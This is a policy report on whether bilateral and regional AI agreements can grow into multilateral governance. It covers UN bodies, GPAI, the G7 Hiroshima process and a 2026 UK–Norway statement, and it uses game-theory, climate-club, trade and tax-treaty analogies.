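# How Bilateral and Regional AI Agreements Relate to Multilateral AI Governance

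## Types of agreement and ways they can be extended

Bilateral and regional AI agreements are agreements between two states, or among the states of one region, to cooperate on testing advanced AI models, exchanging research, building computing capacity or bringing their rules closer together. Multilateral AI governance is the set of rules, bodies and procedures open to all or nearly all states, most of them under the United Nations (UN). In April 2024, the AI safety institutes of the United States and the United Kingdom, government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks, signed a partnership. It was the first formal partnership of its kind, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up its own panel and forum on AI.

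Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a paradox in which governments, companies and international organisations have adopted hundreds of frameworks and principles, yet only a few states take an active and continuous part in the most significant international work. This has led to interest in whether small agreements can grow into wider ones.

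### Size and legal force

A bilateral agreement joins two states, or a state and a body such as the European Union. A regional agreement joins states of one region, which usually make it through a regional organisation such as the African Union. A plurilateral agreement joins a limited group of states that share an interest and need not share a region; the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, works this way. (Some authors write "minilateral" for the same thing.)

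"Multilateral" has more than one meaning. In law, a multilateral treaty is one between several states, as the Inner Temple Library defines it. Natorski starts from the political scientist John Ruggie's 1992 definition, in which three or more states coordinate their relations under general principles of conduct, but also cites Vincent Pouliot, who stresses inclusiveness and distinguishes multilateralism from deals within small groups. The inclusive sense is more useful here, because under the looser definitions any agreement among three states would already be multilateral, leaving no question of how it could grow into one. AI governance is what political scientists call a regime complex, a set of overlapping agreements and bodies on one subject with no agreed order of rank among them.

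An agreement's legal force is separate from its size. A treaty creates rights and duties under international law. A memorandum of understanding is a written statement of intended cooperation that normally creates none, and declarations and statements of intent mostly serve the same purpose. The title doesn't reliably show whether a text is binding. According to material on treaty practice from the Council of Europe, a European human rights organisation, some states use "memorandum of understanding" for binding texts too, while others avoid the term. The wording is a better guide. Treaties have "parties" that "shall" do things and take on "obligations", while non-binding texts have "participants" that "will" do things and make "commitments".

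Treaties and memorandums also differ in procedure. British officials arrange for each treaty to go before Parliament and register it with the UN, according to the government's guidance page *UK Treaties*. Memorandums make "political not legal commitments", according to a UK Parliament guide. The distinction is unclear enough that the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, is working on it. In June 2026, the Commission's drafting committee put forward five draft conclusions on non-binding agreements (Fife, 2026). The aim is to help states tell such agreements from treaties, not to make them binding, according to the legal research centre ICLRC.

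### The wider bodies in late 2026

Four bodies or processes are the most likely places for a smaller agreement to end up. Two belong to the UN. The General Assembly created both in August 2025 through a single resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which limits them to non-military matters.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. They synthesise existing research in one report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel can inform rules but cannot propose them. The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegate called the Panel and its sister forum a "significant overreach of the UN's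 mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The Panel, co-chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 that covers seven domains, including AI science, the economy, security and human rights, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

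Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, compares the UN's AI Panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments help to set the climate panel's questions and approve its summaries, and a full cycle takes six to seven years. The AI Panel reports every year and is designed to limit their involvement. This makes it faster and more independent, but governments that only read its findings aren't committed to them as they would be if they had approved them line by line.

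The second UN body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a yearly meeting of at most two days, open to all member states and also to companies, researchers and civil society. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first, in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. One of its standing themes is the interoperability of national approaches, meaning how far different rules can work together without becoming identical. The Dialogue passes no resolutions, but its two co-chairs write a summary. The UN has come closest to inviting smaller agreements in with the first summary, which listed four areas of emerging convergence. The last of these includes more "coherence and complementarity among existing initiatives", according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

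Agreement in Geneva was still limited. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article by three legal scholars in EJIL: Talk!, compared the delegations' statements and found that the European Union, Australia and Uruguay explicitly appealed to human rights law, while the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. The co-chairs conceded that views differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance, as Joris de Mooij reported for the Center on International Cooperation in *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

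The second Dialogue, in New York on 3–4 May 2027, has a harder task than the first. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold talks among governments to agree "common understandings" on priorities. These feed into the September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, at which the General Assembly may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. The United States, the leading AI power, is unlikely to argue for giving them more authority. In September 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in de Mooij, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, Center on International Cooperation, 2026).

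The other two processes are plurilateral. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly wealthy states, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019, the first intergovernmental standard on AI. In July 2024 it merged its AI work with the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which fifteen founding members launched in 2020. According to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*, the combined partnership has 46 member countries plus the European Union. Its members include the United States, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, but not China. Senegal is the only African member. The partnership can endorse policy papers, set a work programme and admit members, but it cannot regulate.

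The G7's Hiroshima AI Process began under Japan's presidency in 2023 and produced voluntary guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Companies use an OECD framework to report how they apply the code. More than 50 organisations had pledged to use the framework's second version when OECD (2026) announced its launch in May. A Friends Group of countries supports the "spirit" of the process (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community*, 2025).

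### Four routes from small to wide

A smaller agreement is extended when it comes to bind, guide or serve more states. This can happen through accession, copying, replacement or uptake, and each leaves different evidence.

**Accession** means that new states join an existing agreement on its existing terms. It involves a formal act of joining and lengthens the list of members, but leaves the text unchanged. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined GPAI this way in February 2026, the only two states to do so since the merger. A longer list can mislead, however, because its significance depends on what joining requires. An applicant to GPAI must adhere to the OECD's Recommendation on AI, show an active role in responsible AI, be able to supply experts, pay €20,000 a year and win the consent of every existing member. Joining the Hiroshima Friends Group requires far less. The group started with about 49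 countries and regions in May 2024, according to Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off*, and had 66 by March 2026, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. That growth mostly shows that governments are willing to appear on the list. Better evidence would be a new member that changed its law or practice to meet the terms, especially one whose interests differed from the founders'. GPAI's policy makes such cases less likely, since its ministers want to expand "on the basis of shared values", as GPAI (2026) put it after their meeting in India.

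**Copying** means that other states write the same clauses into separate agreements. Showing this requires matching words or procedures, the right order in time, and some sign of contact between the drafters. It also requires ruling out a common source, since two texts that both borrow from the OECD Principles will resemble each other even if neither copied the other. The ITU reports that other countries have adopted the model of the US–UK partnership, and cites a Singapore–UK memorandum of November 2024 and a Canada–UK arrangement of June 2025. Both came after the US–UK partnership, but the UK is a party to all three, so it could equally have been reusing its own template. Finding the same clauses in an agreement that did not involve the UK would be stronger evidence of copying.

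In **replacement**, one common agreement takes the place of several smaller ones. The evidence would be a clause in the wider agreement that ends or overrides the earlier ones, or notices in which states withdraw from them. Replacement has not happened if the old and new agreements are both in force. AI governance has no clear case so far. The closest is the merger of GPAI with the OECD's work, but the result was still a plurilateral body. A post on EJIL: Talk! describes the UN Dialogue as a space that might connect the G7, OECD and regional processes without replacing them.

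**Uptake** means that a wider body adopts methods, standards or data that a smaller agreement produced. The wider body's text should name the source or reproduce its content. Ideally there is also reason to think the body would not have arrived at the same content alone, though this is much harder to establish. The best AI example is the OECD Principles, adopted in May 2019. The OECD recounts that a month later the leaders of the G20, which includes China, endorsed AI principles drawn from them. A second case is the G7's request that the OECD build a way to monitor the Hiroshima code, which the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes. Neither the G20 nor the OECD is a universal body. At the UN, uptake is most likely to happen through the Scientific Panel. Its mandate is to synthesise existing research, so its reports could include results from joint tests by two governments, provided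 the governments publish them or otherwise let the Panel use them.

### A worked example: the United Kingdom and Norway

On 12 November 2026, the British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, and the Norwegian minister for digitalisation, Torgeir Micaelsen, signed a short statement in Oslo alongside a conference. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is typical enough of recent bilateral agreements to be worth reading closely.

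It opens with the two states' shared interests, some common and some complementary. Both are "neighbours, partners and allies" with democratic values, have had a strategic partnership since December 2024, and want the benefits of AI while managing its risks. The complementary interests come from their different strengths in AI, research, secure digital infrastructure and clean energy, and the ministers also mention what cooperation could do for each country's industrial policy. Norway presumably brings more of the energy and Britain more of the AI research. The distinction matters for extending the agreement, because a third state can easily share a worry about unsafe AI but can join an exchange of strengths only if it has something to offer.

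The ministers then "committed to explore" six potential areas of work.

| Area | What the two states will explore | Character of the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Commercial hosting of national computing capacity; trials and adoption of chips and AI hardware from either country | Shared economic interest |
| Defence | Joint development, testing and use of military AI, through Britain's Taskforce RAID and Norway's Defence Centre for Data and AI | Shared security interest |
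| AI security | Best practices in testing and evaluation, between the UK AI Security Institute and AI Norway; knowledge of what advanced AI can do and the risks it carries | Exchange of knowledge |
| International governance | More interoperable rules; ways for British and Norwegian initiatives to support cooperation in multilateral forums, standards and capacity-building | Multilateral forums |
| Research policy | Experience with policies that support research and innovation | Exchange of knowledge |
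| Converging technologies | Views on AI combined with quantum technology, biotechnology and robotics | Exchange of knowledge |

The AI security clause is the closest to safety work. It covers methods and general knowledge but does not provide for mutual recognition, in which each party accepts the other's tests or certificates without repeating them. It also has no rule of originator control, under which a state that receives sensitive information may not pass it on without the supplier's consent. Without such a rule, the two institutes would need some other basis for exchanging confidential findings about a frontier model (one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time).

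After the six areas, the statement names the ministries that will coordinate the work and sets out its own legal status. The text expresses intentions and "does not create rights or obligations under international or domestic law". Cooperation depends on each side's laws, policies and available resources, and nothing in the statement affects other international agreements. Neither government could therefore accuse the other of a legal breach, and either could let the work lapse after an election or a budget cut. Most of the wording is consistent with this status. The two states are "Participants", and they "signed" the text, where a treaty would be "done". The ministers did "agree" to stay in contact, and the Council of Europe material lists "agree" as treaty language, but the express denial of obligations is decisive. The two governments gained speed, since a text of this kind does not go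 through the procedure for ratifying a treaty.

The statement has no clause that would let a third state join, and much of it, such as the pairing of two named defence bodies, would make no sense with a third signatory. Another pair of governments could reuse at least the clauses on AI security and on exchanging views by changing the names. A common agreement could replace the statement without any legal obstacle, because the statement creates no obligations that would have to be terminated. However, the text does not refer to a future common agreement, and it describes the statement as a complement to existing British–Norwegian arrangements.

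Uptake is the remaining possibility, and only the clause on international governance suggests it. That clause names no forum, sets no date and commits neither country to producing a document. The defence clause could not contribute to the UN bodies' work, since their mandate excludes military AI. Another reason to expect little is that the two governments already think alike on these questions. Both countries belong to GPAI, and both supported the UN Panel when its members took office. Norway joined the European Union's statement of welcome, and the British delegate asked the Panel to publish its working procedures. Their agreement therefore reveals little about whether cooperation can extend to governments with different views.

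### Help or hindrance

*Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) argues that coalitions should start with a small core and expand in concentric circles. It holds that a central body for AI would be premature and that the deepest cooperation will come from like-minded allies. For military AI, however, it argues that the core has to be the United States and China, because no broader consensus is possible until those two agree. On this view, the British–Norwegian statement is a small, useful part of an outer circle and does not need a UN role.

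The opposite worry is that these agreements stop gaining members. States that have met their own needs through agreements with friendly states may put less effort into the UN forum, whose inclusiveness makes the process legitimate but also makes convergence harder, as de Mooij observes in the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). States outside the agreements may reject terms they did not help write. When the General Assembly appointed the Panel, Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, again called for "fair inclusion of developing countries" in shaping AI governance.

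Both views predict that small agreements will multiply, so counting agreements cannot show which view is right. They disagree about whether a small agreement makes a wide one more or less likely than it would be otherwise.

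## What theories of cooperation predict

How far a small agreement can grow depends on the kind of problem it addresses. In a coordination problem, each state gains by matching what the others do, but in a defection problem, each gains by breaking the agreement while the others keep it. Both ideas come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

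### Coordination and defection

When two states test frontier models by different methods, a developer that sells in both countries pays for two rounds of tests, and neither government can make much use of the other's results. In a simple model of this problem, each state gets 2 points if both use the same method, whether A or B, and 0 if they don't. Once one state has settled on A, the other does best by choosing A too, and neither then has any reason to switch. An agreement to use A therefore needs no inspectors or penalties. It also becomes more attractive as more states join, because the tenth state to adopt the method can compare results with nine others, while the second can compare with only one. Common test methods should therefore spread unaided once a large enough group uses them.

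Limits on development have a different structure. Suppose the same two states must decide whether to cap the capability of the models their companies train. Each gets 3 points if both impose a cap and 1 if neither does. If only one does, it gets 0 and its rival, now ahead, gets 4. Each state does better by refusing, whether it expects its rival to impose a cap (4 points instead of 3) or to refuse (1 instead of 0), so both refuse and each gets 1. This is the prisoners' dilemma, the standard model of a defection problem. Adding members doesn't solve the problem, because a state outside the agreement gains more when more states hold back. The model therefore predicts that limits on development will not spread on their own, even if the founding agreement is sensible.

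Both predictions are only as reliable as the payoffs they assume. Governments may agree that using the same test method is best and still disagree over whose to use, because the government whose method is chosen doesn't have to change anything. Two rival groups could each settle on their own method and keep it, so an agreement that spread quickly among friendly governments would become an obstacle to a common method. A state can also defect by adopting the common method but applying it leniently to its own companies, which would make other states less willing to trust the results.

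The payoffs for a cap can change too. If governments come to believe that racing ahead alone would endanger their own populations, the payoff for doing so might fall from 4 to 2. Mutual caps then become stable, because a state that expects the other to hold back prefers 3 to 2. Mutual refusal is also stable, since no state wants to be the only one with a cap. This turns the defection problem into a coordination problem, where the difficulty is trust. An agreement that only shares findings about the risks of advanced models could therefore help indirectly with limits, by changing what governments think they would gain from racing.

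It also matters whether outsiders share in the benefits. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, calls benefits excludable when members can withhold them from non-members. Lower tariffs are excludable because a government can charge different rates to different countries. Cuts in ozone-depleting gases are not, because they benefit every country. AI agreements can involve both kinds of benefit. Members can keep test results, computing capacity and early access to models to themselves, but non-members also benefit when capping a model reduces its danger.

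### Why agreements on restraint stay small

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) examines how climate policy is affected by free-riding, in which a country benefits from other countries' emissions cuts without making proportionate cuts of its own. A country acting alone considers only the harm to itself. In the paper's simplified model, it sets a carbon price equal to the worldwide damage from a ton of carbon dioxide multiplied by its own share of world output. The average of these prices across the world's actual economies is about 12 percent of the efficient price.

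Two countries can do better if each counts the other's harm as well as its own, but a club that starts this way can stop growing before every country joins. An example with ten identical states and the same type of cost structure shows where the growth stops. Each unit of restraint by any state is worth 1 to every one of the ten, and a state that restrains itself by q units loses q²/2. A state acting alone chooses 1 unit, because it would lose more than it gained from any further restraint. In a club of m members, each member counts the benefit to all m and so chooses m units.

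| Members in the club | Payoff to a member that stays | Payoff to a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

With no club, each state gets 9.5, so a full club would make every state far better off. But a state that leaves the full club gets 81.5, because the other nine still restrain themselves by 9 units each while it restrains itself by only 1. Clubs of four or more lose members until two or three are left.

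Nordhaus derives the same sizes for identical countries, regardless of how many there are or how severe the damage is, and calls the result the "small coalition paradox". If ten such countries form five pairs, the average carbon price is double the level without any agreement, but only a fifth of the efficient level. By this logic, many bilateral deals on restraint would bring a modest improvement but never grow into a general agreement.

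States deal with each other repeatedly, so members of an agreement could punish a defector by suspending their own restraint for a while. This can work between two states, but in a larger group the punishment also hurts every member that complied. A small contributor can also reasonably doubt that the others would ruin the agreement to punish it.

The paradox may be less discouraging for AI than for climate. Nearly every country produces emissions, but only a handful develop advanced AI systems and chips, as the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out. A coalition of the right two countries could therefore cover much of the problem. When the countries in Nordhaus's model differ in size, the largest pairs with the second-largest. For AI, that would mean an agreement between the United States and China, which is also where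 Kerry and colleagues would start on military AI. However, an agreement between leading countries lasts only while other countries remain well behind.

### Building blocks and stumbling blocks

Trade agreements can withhold their benefits from non-members, so it is easier to imagine them growing. In 1991, the economist Jagdish Bhagwati asked whether regional trade blocs are building blocks or stumbling blocks for free trade under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 multilateral trade agreement. A bloc is a building block if it makes wider free trade more likely and a stumbling block if it makes it less likely.

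A bilateral or regional agreement could become a stumbling block to a wider one if its members would lose an advantage. A firm that sells tariff-free to a partner country while its foreign rivals pay 10 percent loses its advantage when the tariff falls for everyone, so it has a reason to lobby against the wider deal. Something similar could happen in AI if two governments recognised each other's safety tests. Their companies would save the cost of repeated testing and would have little reason to welcome an agreement that gave competitors the same saving.

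A wider agreement also reduces the number of texts that states have to negotiate and update. If each of n states makes a separate deal with every other, each has n−1 partners. Every deal is shared by two states, so the total is n(n−1)/2. Ten states would need 45 deals, and the 193 members of the United Nations would need 18,528, compared with one text for a common agreement. When a test method goes out of date, states would have to amend every deal that has to change as a result.

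The figure of 18,528 exaggerates the pressure, though, because most pairs of states have no frontier models to test and no urgent reason to make a deal. States can also work through a hub, which requires only 192 deals if one state signs with each of the others. The United Kingdom's agreements with the United States, Singapore and Canada look like the beginnings of such a hub. But a hub leaves its partners unconnected to one another and gives the central state a reason to keep them apart.

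Richard Baldwin's domino theory (1993) is the main argument that regional trade agreements are building blocks for multilateral ones. When neighbouring countries form a bloc, exporters in the countries left out lose sales to competitors inside it, so they press their governments harder to join. A government that was already close to joining then does so. Exporters still outside the larger bloc lose more sales and put the same pressure on the next government, so the bloc can expand without anyone planning it. Baldwin and Jaimovich (2010), in *Are Free Trade Agreements Contagious?*, tested a version of this theory on trade data and found that the agreements were contagious.

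A second example shows how much the outcome depends on the starting conditions. Ten states have costs of joining a club of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, and the two with the lowest costs have already founded it. A state joins if its benefit at least equals its cost. Suppose each existing member adds 1.5 to a newcomer's benefit. The state with a cost of 3 gains 2 × 1.5 = 3 and joins. With three members, the benefit rises to 4.5, so the state with a cost of 4 joins too. By the time the state with a cost of 10 decides, the club has nine members and the benefit is 13.5, so all ten states end up in the club.

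If each member is worth only 1, the state with a cost of 3 would gain 2 by joining, so it stays out. This gives no other state more reason to join, and the club stops at two. The same would happen if each member were worth 1.49, since the first newcomer would gain 2.98 against a cost of 3. Once that state had joined, later ones would gain well more than their costs, but the club never gets that far. With five founders instead of two, a value of 1.2 would be enough to bring in all the rest. A small shortfall at the start can therefore look, years later, like a lack of interest in cooperation, even though the other states would have joined a slightly larger founding group.

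An eleventh state with a cost of 25 would never join, because membership would offer it only 15 even with all ten others inside and each worth 1.5. A club can therefore include almost every state and still lack the one that matters most. In AI, the state with the highest cost is likely to be a leading developer, because it has the most to give up by accepting limits and the least need of other states' technology. Its cost might be quite low for an agreement on test methods. But if the agreement set limits, the ten states willing to join could be ones with little to limit, so the number of members would not show how much risk the agreement covered.

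The domino effect also depends on the bloc admitting newcomers. In their work on free trade negotiations, Aghion and colleagues cite a 1996 paper by Yi for the result that a bloc which admits every country that asks is likely to lead to worldwide free trade. If members can refuse applicants, they may do so to keep their advantage. The Global Partnership on AI is in this respect closer to a closed bloc, because every existing member must consent before a new one can join.

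Baldwin later doubted that the old question suited newer agreements. In *21st Century Regionalism*, Baldwin (2010) argues that modern trade combines goods, investment and services, and that regional deals supplied the deeper rules this required while the World Trade Organization (WTO) was busy with other things. The implications of such deals for the world trading system are quite different from those the traditional theory suggests. AI agreements resemble these newer deals more than tariff cuts. They deal with domestic rules and technical methods, and they often come before any multilateral rule exists, so there may be no wider bargain for them to undermine.

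### Penalties for staying outside

An agreement can't attract members with benefits that outsiders get anyway. Nordhaus proposes a club that penalizes countries for staying out. Members would agree on a minimum domestic carbon price, reached by whatever means each prefers, and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The penalty has to come from outside the climate agreement because members would harm themselves if they punished a free-rider by emitting more. A small tariff instead brings a net gain to the countries that impose it, so they have no reason to avoid using it.

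In one example, the United States is deciding whether to join a club of high-income countries with a target price of $25 a ton. Without tariffs, joining would leave it $8.2 billion a year worse off. With a 4 percent tariff, it would lose $15.6 billion a year in trade by staying out and gain $36.7 billion a year by joining and levying the tariff on the remaining outsiders. After subtracting the original $8.2 billion loss, joining would leave it $44.1 billion a year better off than staying out.

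Nordhaus then ran a model of 15 regions through 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. No region joined a club without a tariff. With tariffs, participation tended to fall as the target carbon price rose. At targets of $12.50 and $25 a ton, low tariffs brought in all or most regions. At $100, even a 10 percent tariff did not achieve full participation. Cutting emissions that far was so expensive that most countries preferred to pay the tariff, and with few members, there were few countries to impose it.

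High carbon intensity kept countries out, so the club had most difficulty attracting some of the economies where cuts mattered most. Across the 40 combinations that included a tariff, Canada took part in 88 percent and the European Union in 83 percent, against 63 percent for China, 53 percent for India and 45 percent for South Africa. The countries that stayed out are in a similar position to the eleventh state in the earlier illustration, except that the club can penalize them. If each of the ten members in that illustration also imposed a penalty worth 1 on outsiders, the eleventh state would lose 10 by staying out. Avoiding that loss, together with the 15 that membership offers, would just cover its cost of 25.

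The model assumes that outsiders don't retaliate, and its results would be weaker if they did. Uniform penalty tariffs would also conflict with existing trade law. Nordhaus accepts this and proposes amending international trade law to allow the tariffs and forbid retaliation. But the club would then need wide agreement on trade law before it could begin to produce wide agreement on climate. He also warns against using the method for every worthy cause, since the amendments are meant to mark climate change as an especially grave threat.

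An AI club would need its own penalty, such as withholding advanced chips, computing services or access to members' markets. Unlike the tariff, a ban on chip sales costs the exporting country revenue, and its companies will want the ban lifted. It also gives the excluded state a reason to build its own supply, which weakens the penalty as that supply grows. Denying market access to models that have not passed the club's tests seems closer to what Nordhaus had in mind, but it would do little to a state whose companies sell mainly at home, or one that develops models for its own military.

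### Starting small or starting wide

If an agreement can grow, its founders still have to choose whom to invite first. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that founders have rational grounds for leaving some states out at the beginning. An agreement that starts with committed members can set demanding terms, then admit other states as they become willing to meet them. It should end up deeper than one that began with every state, meaning that its members change their behaviour more.

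Gilligan explains the reasoning with eleven states arranged in a line, from the one that wants the least pollution to the one that wants the most. Members vote on a single pollution limit, and the middle member's preference wins. If all eleven states join, the limit is the sixth state's preference, but if only the five strictest join, it is the third state's, which is much stricter. The European Community began with six states for a similar reason, since some other European governments did not want to integrate as far. Kerry and colleagues' plan for AI coalitions that grow in concentric circles follows the same logic.

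Gilligan objects that the trade-off between depth and breadth comes from assuming that all members must adopt the same policy. Many treaties let members make different commitments. The Kyoto Protocol gave each country its own emissions target, and the GATT admitted some of the world's most protectionist states without its founders loosening their own commitments to accommodate them. In his model, states bargain over a treaty that gives each member its own limit.

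In one numerical example, the broader treaty is also deeper. Four states would each choose to pollute 1 unit, and a fifth would choose 2. A treaty among the first four leaves total pollution at about 3.47, while one that includes the fifth lowers it to about 2.18. The fifth state cuts its pollution by only a third, but this benefits the others enough that three of them accept much tighter limits than they would without it.

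The result depends on the strong assumption, which Gilligan acknowledges, that the treaty takes effect only if every invited state accepts it, so no state can free-ride by refusing. In the numerical example, the fifth state would be better off if the other four went ahead without it. Real treaties rarely give every invited state a veto. Another argument for starting small is that breadth could cause problems later, even if it does not reduce an agreement's depth at its founding. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the GATT and the WTO, considers whether this happens as new members make consensus harder to reach.

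For AI, whether to start with a small group or invite many states probably depends on the subject. A common test method is a single policy for everyone, so Downs and colleagues' advice applies fairly well, and a few capable institutes can agree on a demanding method before a larger group weakens it. Limits on development could vary by country, which favours Gilligan's advice to invite many states. But his laggard keeps the most generous limit, and states may find that harder to accept for AI than for pollution, because a higher cap on its models might give a country a military advantage, while emitting more ozone-depleting gas than its neighbours does not.

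### Many bodies and no order of rank

The theories so far concern whether one agreement will grow. In practice, several agreements on the same subject exist at once and affect each other. Raustiala and Victor studied such a case, the rules on who owns plant genes, in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004). For most of history, seeds and plant samples were free for anyone to use. During the twentieth century, they became the property of states and companies. No single negotiation brought this about. At least five sets of international arrangements dealt with parts of the question, including a convention on plant breeders' rights, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property and the UN convention on biodiversity.

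Raustiala and Victor make four predictions about regime complexes. Rules already in force narrow the choices open to later negotiators. States go forum shopping, taking each issue to the body most likely to give them what they want. Legal inconsistencies build up at the boundaries between agreements, and negotiators try to contain them with savings clauses, which set out how one agreement relates to others. Finally, states write broad rules, work out the details in practice, and later revise the formal rules to match what worked best. The British–Norwegian statement on AI already has a rudimentary savings clause, an assurance that nothing in the statement affects other international agreements.

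Under the last of these expectations, a method that two governments have tried and found useful could become the model for a wider rule as others adopt it, without a central body ordering it. The case of plant genes is mildly encouraging, since a broad consensus on property rights emerged in the late 1990s. But the change took decades, and companies and governments with a great deal of money at stake pushed for it. Developing and industrialised countries continued to disagree about how to share the profits.

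Robert Keohane, a political scientist, and David Victor then made a positive case for such arrangements in climate policy. *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (Victor and Keohane 2010) argues that a regime complex can have advantages over any "politically feasible" comprehensive regime, above all because it is easier to adapt. A feasible regime, meaning one that governments would agree to, may be much weaker than the ideal one. A diagram in a 2010 lecture by Keohane shows bilateral initiatives such as Norway–Indonesia and UK–China alongside the UN climate treaties, as parts of the same complex. On this view, a bilateral deal can be useful even if it never grows into something larger.

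The parts of a regime complex may not work well together. Keohane and Victor judge a regime complex by six standards: coherence, effectiveness, determinacy (clear enough rules), sustainability, accountability and epistemic quality (rules that fit the best available knowledge). A set of AI agreements could easily be flexible and still fail on coherence or accountability.

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp applied the debate to AI in 2020, in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* They drew arguments for and against centralisation from the history of other international regimes. A central body has more political weight and spares governments from having to attend many overlapping forums. But it may be slow and brittle, and strict rules put off the states it needs, which is the dilemma Downs and colleagues described. Forum shopping can also be useful, because it may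 let a state escape a forum that isn't working. Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central institution for a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but that locking in a bad design could be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to persist for the time being and advised watching whether the separate bodies were organising themselves or proving inadequate.

Four years later, a Carnegie Endowment paper argued more firmly for separate institutions, on the grounds that AI is too varied and relations between the great powers too difficult for any one global body. The founders of OpenAI had proposed such a body for superintelligence a year earlier, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the UN Secretary-General had supported the idea. According to the paper, separate institutions can work on different problems at the same time, and each can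 choose its members to suit the issue, from the whole UN to a narrow coalition. They can also start with non-binding principles, because binding treaties will be impossible for many AI issues in the near future.

The first objection the paper considers is incoherence. With nobody in charge, some tasks get done twice and others not at all, and it becomes hard to hold any government to account. The paper proposes that countries negotiate shared principles from the outset. This answer is weaker than it seems, because shared principles among all the major powers are a form of the wide agreement that is hard to reach, although an easier one. The 2019 OECD Principles and their G20 successor show that governments can agree on general language, but not that such agreement makes their later rules compatible.

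The other objection is rivalry, since a state that dislikes an existing forum can set up a competing one. The paper predicts this particularly between adversaries such as the United States and China, and cites cyberspace as an example of how far discord among major powers can fragment governance. It proposes wider participation on some issues as a remedy, as when Britain invited China to the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. A coalition loses little by inviting a rival to work on scientific evidence or test methods, where every extra participant makes the common approach more useful. But on collective security, which the paper also assigns to the regime complex, a rival can attend the meetings and still gain by defecting.

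## What happened in tax, investment, trade and arms control

Tax havens are a well-documented case of states that gain by staying outside an agreement while others comply. When some havens agreed after 2009 to share bank information, money moved from their banks to banks in havens that had not. A common standard later closed part of that gap. Economists have measured its effects more closely than those of most other wide agreements. Governments tried and failed to set a common standard for investment treaties. They had more success with trade in computer equipment and with nuclear weapons, by different means.

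### Tax: from bilateral treaties to a common standard

For decades, banks in places such as Switzerland and the Cayman Islands held foreigners' money without telling their home governments. From the late 1990s, the OECD urged these tax havens to sign bilateral treaties promising to answer questions about individual taxpayers. Most declined until the financial crisis. In April 2009, the G20 threatened sanctions against any haven that did not sign at least 12 such treaties, and by the end of the year the havens had signed more than 300.

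The target did not specify which countries the treaties had to cover. Almost a third of the treaties that havens signed in 2009 were with other havens and did nothing for the countries losing tax revenue. The treaties were also hard to use, because a government needed a documented suspicion about a particular person before it could make a request. The United States made 894 requests between 2006 and 2010 under more than 80 treaties, while one Swiss bank admitted having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

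Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy*, measured how the treaties affected bank deposits. They used confidential figures on deposits in 13 havens between late 2003 and mid-2011, which the Bank for International Settlements collects from central banks. The figures showed, for example, how much French residents held in Switzerland each quarter. They compared pairs of countries before and after a treaty with pairs that had none, allowing for lasting differences between pairs and for shocks that hit every pair at once. A treaty lowered deposits by about 11 percent. If tax evaders owned half the deposits, theirs fell by roughly 22 percent.

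Little of this money seems to have returned to its owners' home countries, since total deposits across all the havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion. Each additional treaty that a country such as France signed raised French deposits by about 1.2 percent in every haven that had no treaty with France, and had no effect in havens that did. Deposits grew by 60 percent in Cyprus, which signed two treaties that met the OECD's standard, and fell by 15 percent in Guernsey, which signed 19. A haven therefore had good reason not to sign more than its 12 treaties.

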